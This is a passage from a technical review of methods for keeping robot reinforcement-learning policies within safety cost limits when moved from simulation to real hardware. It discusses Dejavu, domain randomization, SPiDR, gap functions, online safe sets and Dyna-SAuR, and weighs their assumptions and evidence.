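The zero-failure bound is the special case in which every recording has zero cost and Dejavu always makes the largest bet that cannot make its capital negative, λ = 1/(1 − m). The capital after n recordings is then 1/(1 − m)^n, which reaches 20 when (1 − m)^n = 0.05. In practice, Dejavu bets at most half as much, so it needs about twice as many zero-cost recordings to reach 20.

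Dejavu replaces the current policy with the candidate if the upper bound, plus a small allowance for costs after the recordings end, is within the cost limit. Otherwise the robot collects more recordings, and Dejavu rejects the candidate if it still fails this test when the recordings reach a maximum. Dejavu can reuse the same recordings for the next candidate.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass by mistake. If a developer independently tested 50 unsafe candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passed would be 92%. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total probability of error among all future tests. It releases this total in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole, however many tests follow. In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, and another 2.5% covered the possibility that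 the initial policy was unsafe, so the probability of ever using an unsafe policy was at most 10%.

A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it can produce candidates whose real cost is close to the limit or above it. A candidate closer to the limit needs more recordings to pass, and halving its margin below the limit can quadruple the number needed. A candidate above the limit should not pass, however much data is collected.

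The guarantee depends on several conditions:

| Condition | What could break it on a robot |
|---|---|
| The initial policy is safe | Nobody has tested it adequately on the real plant |
| The weights stay below a known maximum | The candidate often chooses actions that the current policy rarely takes |
| The recordings do not influence the candidate | A developer adjusts the candidate after looking at them |
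| The recordings are independent and start from the same distribution of states | The robot works continuously and never resets |
| The plant's dynamics stay the same | Parts wear, or the robot starts to carry a new load |

The weights also require the current policy to be somewhat random. If the policy always chooses the same torque in a given state, its recordings contain no information about any other torque there.

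### The evidence for Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks, with 20 random seeds each. Their "production" environment, the plant on which the policy finally runs, is another simulation in all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What incurs a cost | Training simulator | "Production" environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Speed above 3.21 metres per second | Standard motor gain, mass and damping | Gain 10–30% higher; mass up to 10% lower; damping up to 20% lower |
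| Robot moving to a goal | Entering a hazard | Standard motor gain, mass and damping | Gain 10–30% higher; mass from 10% lower to 5% higher; damping 10–35% lower; commands one step late |
| Crossing a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid | Stepping on an icy tile | Success parameter of 0.5 | Success parameter of 0.3–0.4 |

The changes made the training simulators underestimate cost. Dejavu met its guarantee in all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An earlier method that also tests candidate policies on recorded data was safe but hardly improved its policy. SPiDR, which trains cautiously in simulation and runs no such test, was also safe, but its level of caution had to be tuned separately for each benchmark. A method that trained directly in the production environment earned the most reward but often used policies that exceeded the cost limit.

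Twenty seeds are too few to confirm the 10% guarantee by experiment. Even if none of the 20 runs had ever used an unsafe policy, the zero-failure bound for that benchmark would be 13.9%. Support for the 10% figure must therefore come mainly from the proof, whose conditions the experiments did not fully meet.

Tangri and Calliess cap the weights at about 2.7 because a product of many ratios can become enormous. When the cap takes effect, it makes the candidate's estimated cost too low, so the candidate looks safer than it is. The weights would average exactly 1 without the cap, but they averaged 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the robot moving to a goal and 0.98 for the frozen lake.

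For the running robot, the cost limit was 5 on a scale where breaking the speed limit at every step costs 100. If the cap removed a fifth of the weight at every step, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, four times the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the early steps count most towards the cost and their weights have had less time to grow. Still, the strict guarantee does not cover this benchmark, so the good result there is only experimental evidence.

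Dejavu also needs a lot of data. It used an average of 9.6 million production steps per seed for the running robot, 8.7 million for the robot moving to a goal and 0.8 million for the frozen lake. A physical robot that acts 50 times a second would take about 53 hours to record 9.6 million steps. That is feasible for a machine already in daily use, if it returns to a similar starting state before each recording.

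## Can training avoid relying on a single plant?

Several training methods try to make a policy safe on more than one plant. All of them still make an assumption about the real plant, but a weaker one than that it matches the training plant. For example, they may assume that the real plant resembles a range of simulated ones, or that the robot can identify its own plant while it works.

### Domain randomization

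In domain randomization, an engineer chooses ranges for the plant's parameters, and the simulator samples each training plant from them. The premise is that the real plant lies within these ranges, or close enough to behave like the simulated plants.

When there is a cost limit d, the usual constraint applies to the average over the sampled plants:

average of C(plant) ≤ d

where C(plant) is the policy's expected cost on one plant. Suppose the limit is 10 and training uses two plants equally often, a robot on a dry floor and the same robot on a wet floor. The policy costs 0 on the dry floor and 20 on the wet one. The average is exactly 10, so the policy passes. If the real floor is wet, the cost is 20, twice the limit, even though training included exactly this plant.

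A developer could instead require a cost of at most 10 on every sampled plant, which would reject this policy. As and colleagues note that such worst-case methods usually require substantial changes to existing training software. The problem is also harder, because the plant with the highest cost may not be the one with the lowest reward. A policy that cannot sense how wet the floor is must be as cautious on a dry floor as on a wet one.

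Widening the ranges doesn't always help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The policy still exceeded its cost limit in the test simulator, which included forces between tyres and ground that the training simulator left out. Widening the throttle range adds variation in how strongly the car accelerates, but it doesn't simulate skidding.

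### How SPiDR penalises disagreement

As and colleagues designed SPiDR to make the policy more cautious where the simulated plants disagree. It changes ordinary domain randomization only in how it records the cost. At each time step:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the simulated robot moves to its next state as usual.
2. The simulator also calculates the next state from the same starting state and action under n other randomly drawn plants.
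3. SPiDR takes the variance of these n predictions for each number in the state and adds the variances together to get v.
4. It records the cost as c + λv instead of c, where λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

A standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the recorded costs.

In one example, the robot arm's forearm is horizontal and turning at 0.8 radians per second, and the two extra plants have loads of 2 and 4 kg. After 0.01 seconds with a torque of 8 newton-metres, the predicted speeds are 0.836 and 0.916 radians per second. Each is 0.04 from their average, so the variance is 0.0016. With λ = 50, this adds a penalty of 0.08 to the recorded cost. Halving the torque reduces the penalty to a quarter, because the load matters only through its effect on the torque.

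As and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mapped v for a simulated pole on a cart. Disagreement generally grew with the size of the action. For any nonzero action, it was greatest with the pole near upright, where small differences in motion grow quickly.

Training with extra plants requires only modest additional computation. In three simulated tasks, eight or more extra plants kept the policy within its limit, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32.

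### The race car and the Unitree Go1

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on two physical robots. The first was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Each collision had a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes had higher costs. Leaving the arena also had a cost. The second was a four-legged Unitree Go1 that followed commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every time step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, because such movements can make the legs collide.

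| Robot | Real trials | Domain randomization | SPiDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | 5 | Met the limit in simulation, broke it on the car | Met the limit in both |
| Unitree Go1 | 10 | Met the limit in simulation, broke it on the robot | Met the limit in both |

On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the policy trained with ordinary domain randomization often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. The safety result was the same when As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm.

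This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers measured the same cost in simulation and on hardware for both methods. Five or ten trials give only a rough estimate of an average cost, but domain randomization exceeded the limit by so much that chance probably doesn't explain it.

A comparison with RAMU, an existing robust training method, is less informative. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. RAMU trained on a single nominal plant, and As and colleagues suspect that it failed mainly because it lacked domain randomization.

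They also tried a simpler remedy on the car by training with a lower cost limit. Neither a limit of 7.5 nor one of 0 made the real car safe. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the constraint. A lower limit also requires extra caution in every state, even where the simulator is accurate.

### What SPiDR's guarantee requires

As and colleagues prove that a policy meets its limit on the real plant if the penalty during training is large enough. The Wasserstein bound on the change in cost implies that, for each state and action, a penalty of γL_C/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between the real plant and any simulated one is sufficient. The theorem also assumes that some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included.

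SPiDR uses λv in place of this penalty, and a second theorem relates v to the distance. With high probability,

largest Wasserstein distance ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where C₁ to C₄ are positive and change at most slowly with n. The last two terms shrink as n grows. The number ε limits how far the real plant may differ from the average of the simulated plants, and no amount of extra simulation reduces it.

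The proof also requires a minimum spread in the simulated predictions, because v is a variance, which scales with the square of the spread. If the predictions move ten times closer together, v becomes a hundred times smaller, but the real plant may be as far from them as before.

An effect that every simulated plant omits can therefore escape the penalty. When the arm's motor is off, the 2 kg and 4 kg loads fall at the same rate, so v is zero. If a snagged cable pulls the real forearm down, the forearm accelerates faster than either simulated arm, but v is still zero. A larger λ would not help, because λ multiplies v.

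Disagreement can still signal an omitted effect if it is large in the same states as the effect. In the simulated race-car test, where training left out the tyre forces, SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. A car near the edge of control is probably sensitive to both throttle and tyres. The theorem doesn't guarantee this overlap, so it depends on the robot and the task.

λ also needs tuning. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. The developer then tests policies on the real robot with smaller and smaller values of λ, until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first policy is safe only if the initial λ was large enough, which the developer has to judge from experience with the simulator. Each reduction then spends some of the safety margin to gain reward. With only a few trials per value, a developer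 could easily stop at a policy whose true cost is slightly above the limit.

### Training against disturbed actions

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) disturb the policy's actions in a single training plant. Earlier work on safe transfer assumed that the dynamics relevant to safety stay the same after training. Zubia and colleagues assume only that the possible new dynamics differ from one another by a bounded amount.

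In one version of their method, an adversary learns to cause as much cost as possible, and the plant receives the mixture

(1 − α) × policy's action + α × adversary's action

where α sets the adversary's strength. On the arm, an adversary with α = 1/3 that always proposes zero torque removes a third of the policy's torque. A 2 kg load then moves exactly as a 3 kg load would with the full torque, so the policy has in effect trained on the heavier plant. Zubia and colleagues also test random noise in place of the adversary, and a reward for varied actions.

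Action disturbances cannot reproduce every change. A walking robot has no motor that pushes its torso sideways, for example, so no disturbance of its motor commands has quite the same effect as a shove.

They prove that, for any bounded set of new plants, there is a distance δ such that a policy that is safe on every plant within δ of the training plant is also safe on every new plant. The proof sets δ to the largest distance between the training plant and any of the new ones, so the result follows almost directly from the definition. The difficult part is finding δ for a real robot and training a policy that is safe on every plant within that distance. The link between α and δ is known only in special cases, so Zubia and colleagues choose α by experiment.

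The theorem also requires that both plants accept the same actions, that the new plant's states can be translated into the old plant's without losing information about safety, and that the cost limit in training is no higher than the one applied later. Training needs no data from the new plant.

A policy trained only for safety might learn to stand still, so Zubia and colleagues reward it for moving around. This policy, called the guide, protects a second policy, the student, which learns the actual task on the new plant. The student acts until the first cost in an episode, and then the guide takes over. This can keep the accumulated cost low, but it is unsuitable for a constraint that forbids any violation, because the guide steps in only after one has occurred. In the experiments, guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs, and some transfers were completely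 safe.

### Measuring a simulator's error

A designer can also measure how wrong a model is and build a controller that tolerates that much error. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed, noisy simulator. Their gap function γᵢ(x, u), which is unrelated to the discount factor γ, satisfies

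|average next value of xᵢ in the simulator − value predicted by the model| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for each number xᵢ in the state. A gap function can be large in a tight turn and small on a straight path, so the controller needs extra caution only where the model is poor. Akella and colleagues' estimate of the gap, by contrast, was a single number for all situations, although they measured it on physical robots.

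To find the function, Sangeerth and colleagues choose sample states that cover the whole state space and run the simulator many times from each one with every permitted input. They then fit the smallest function that lies above all the measured differences, with added margins for noise and for the states between the samples.

The noise margins determine how many runs the method needs. Suppose random noise moves one state variable by a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. For 95% confidence, the method needs 60 runs per state and input with two margins of 1 cm each, and 6,000 with margins of 1 mm. For a wheeled robot with three state variables, 20 sample values for each and 10 possible inputs, it would need 4.8 million simulated steps even with the wider margins. A grid with 20 values for each of RABBIT's 14 state variables would have more than 10¹⁸ states.

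An earlier version of the method assumed a simulator without noise. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran a controller from that version 1,000 times from the same starting point in Gazebo, a simulator with noise, the robot collided in 44 runs. The new function accounts for noise, but it bounds only the average next state, so the controller needs a separate allowance for single steps that fall far from the average. The stated confidence also applies to each state and input separately, and a robot passes through many of them in one run.

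The guarantee holds only for the detailed simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality. They tested the method in simulation, on a wheeled robot and a pendulum. Applying it directly to a physical robot would require placing the robot in every sample state many times, which is rarely practical.

### Adapting after deployment

A robot that can identify its plant while it works doesn't need to stay equally cautious about every possible plant, but it does need protection before it has collected any data.

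In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai start with a set of plausible parameter values, such as a range of masses. In simulation, they train a backup policy solely to avoid danger, using the robot's state and an estimate of the parameters as inputs. At every step of deployment, the robot's computer simulates the backup policy from the current state under each plausible value. If the robot would keep a minimum distance from danger in every simulation, it may take any action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Each measured movement then narrows the set of plausible values.

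Before the first update, the only protection comes from planning for the worst case over the initial set. In one example, a simulated car travels at 2.0 metres per second, but the initial estimate is 1.8. A controller that relies only on this estimate hits an obstacle. With an initial range of 1.2 to 2.4, the car turns early enough to avoid it. If the range never narrows, the car remains safe but turns so early that it misses its goal.

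Shih and colleagues prove that the method never overestimates safety over the simulated period if the list of plausible values is finite and contains the true one. For continuous quantities such as mass, they check closely spaced values and give up the strict guarantee.

They tested the method in 200 simulated trials per setting. From ordinary starting states, it did about as well as a controller with a fixed estimate. From starting states close to danger, with the larger of two ranges of error in the mass, the share of trials without a collision was:

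| Simulated robot | Fixed estimate | Online updates |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 85% | 99.5% |
| Arm with three links | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Arm with three links and damped joints | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 85% | 95% |

Updates helped in every case, but the three-link arm still collided in most trials. Knowing the mass does not prevent a collision when the robot starts where its backup policy cannot avoid the obstacle.

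The damped arm also tested an error that updates could not remove, because the method assumed the wrong damping and never corrected it. The method still did well, so it can tolerate some error of this kind, but such an error can also make an update harmful. If the effect of damping is mistaken for a heavier load, the method may settle on the wrong mass and drop the true value from its list. Each safety check on the arms also took about 0.2 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that has to act 50 times a second.

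*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) updates its safety predictions after each run instead of after each step. It trains a large collection of policies in simulation and gives each one its lowest safety score across many sampled plants. These scores are the initial predictions for the real robot. The method subtracts an uncertainty margin from each prediction and excludes any policy whose result is below the safety limit. After each run, it compares the measured score with the prediction and revises the predictions for similar policies.

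The first run therefore depends only on the simulated scores and the margin, and the robot learns of any failure only afterwards. Kaushik and colleagues also assume that the real parameters lie in a known set. In simulated and physical experiments, the method found good policies within a minute of interaction and caused fewer safety violations than the alternatives they tested.

Other methods protect the robot in the meantime by limiting what it does. Han and Feng adjust how much risk the policy may take during deployment. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, keeps using an older, safe policy until its replacement passes a test.

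### Training on the robot itself

If a policy trains on the robot it will control, the assumption in Remark 4 is true, at least during training. The main difficulty is keeping the robot safe while it learns. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method that starts with a policy from a simulator and continues training it on hardware, so the first hardware runs still depend on how good the simulator was.

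Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, replace the hand-built simulator with a model learned from recorded motion. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three stages:

1. Seven neural networks learn to predict the robot's next state from the recordings. Where the recordings are sparse, the networks tend to disagree.
2. A safety filter trains inside this learned model. It has to avoid failures such as falling, and also any state and action where the networks disagree too much.
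3. A policy trains with the filter switched on, partly in the learned model and partly in the robot's actual environment. The new recordings improve the model, so the next filter can allow more.

The recordings come from the true plant, but the filter trains only in the learned model. Eisele and colleagues also evaluate the filter in that model before use, with 1,000 or 2,000 simulated runs, and stop training when the average run length stops increasing. The filter therefore faces a plant mismatch when it first runs on the true plant. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's safety carries over only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever the networks agree.

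They checked this accuracy for one of their two tasks, a pole balanced on a cart. In every tested case where the networks agreed closely enough, the error after one step was below 0.01. The check required placing the cart and pole in thousands of exact states, which was possible because the "actual environment" was itself a simulator. The other task, a two-legged walker in MuJoCo, was also simulated.

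Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per training run with the cart, and at least a hundred times fewer failures than the other methods on both tasks. These counts exclude the initial recordings, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. Training required 30,000 steps of this data for the cart and 4 million for the walker. At 50 steps per second, 4 million steps would take a physical robot about 22 hours. Half of the recorded actions were completely random, which could easily damage a real walking robot. Recordings from ordinary operation could replace this data, but they would have to cover a wide range of actions.

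The original problem returns if the robot later wears or carries a new load. Suppose the seven networks have learned from an arm with a 2 kg load, and the arm then picks up 3 kg. In familiar positions and at familiar speeds, all seven still predict the motion of the arm with the 2 kg load, so their predictions agree closely but are wrong. Disagreement among the networks is a sign of unfamiliar states and actions, but it can't be used to detect a change in the plant.

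Further training would eventually correct the model, but Dyna-SAuR retrains it only after 40,000 steps, which would take over 13 minutes at 50 steps per second. The training data would still include the old recordings as well as the new ones. Comparing each prediction with the measured motion would reveal the change much sooner, though only after the arm had started to move with the heavier load.

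### The approaches compared

| Approach | What it assumes instead | Data needed | Guarantee | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | The real plant resembles the sampled ones | Simulation, with a range for each uncertain parameter | None for any particular plant | Broke its cost limit on a race car and a Unitree Go1 |
| SPiDR | Disagreement between simulated plants, times λ, covers their distance from the real one | Simulation, plus real trials to tune λ | Expected cost within the limit if the penalty is large enough | Met its limit in 5 race-car trials and 10 Go1 trials |
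| Disturbed actions: Zubia and colleagues | The possible new plants differ by a bounded amount | One training plant; α chosen by experiment | Safe on the new plants if safe on every plant within δ | None reported |
| Gap functions: Sangeerth and colleagues | A detailed simulator is close to reality | Repeated simulator runs from states covering the whole space | A probable limit on the model's average error relative to the simulator | None |
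| Online safe sets: Shih and colleagues | The true parameters are in the initial set | Simulation, then measurements at every step | Never overestimates safety over the simulated period, if the set is finite and contains the truth | None |
| Choice among stored policies: Kaushik and colleagues | The real parameters are in a known set | Simulation, then one real run per update | None that is strict; a margin for uncertainty | Physical experiments with under a minute of interaction |
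| Dyna-SAuR | The learned model is accurate wherever its networks agree, and the plant does not change | 30,000 to 4 million initial steps without safety constraints | None that is strict; depends on the model's accuracy | None |
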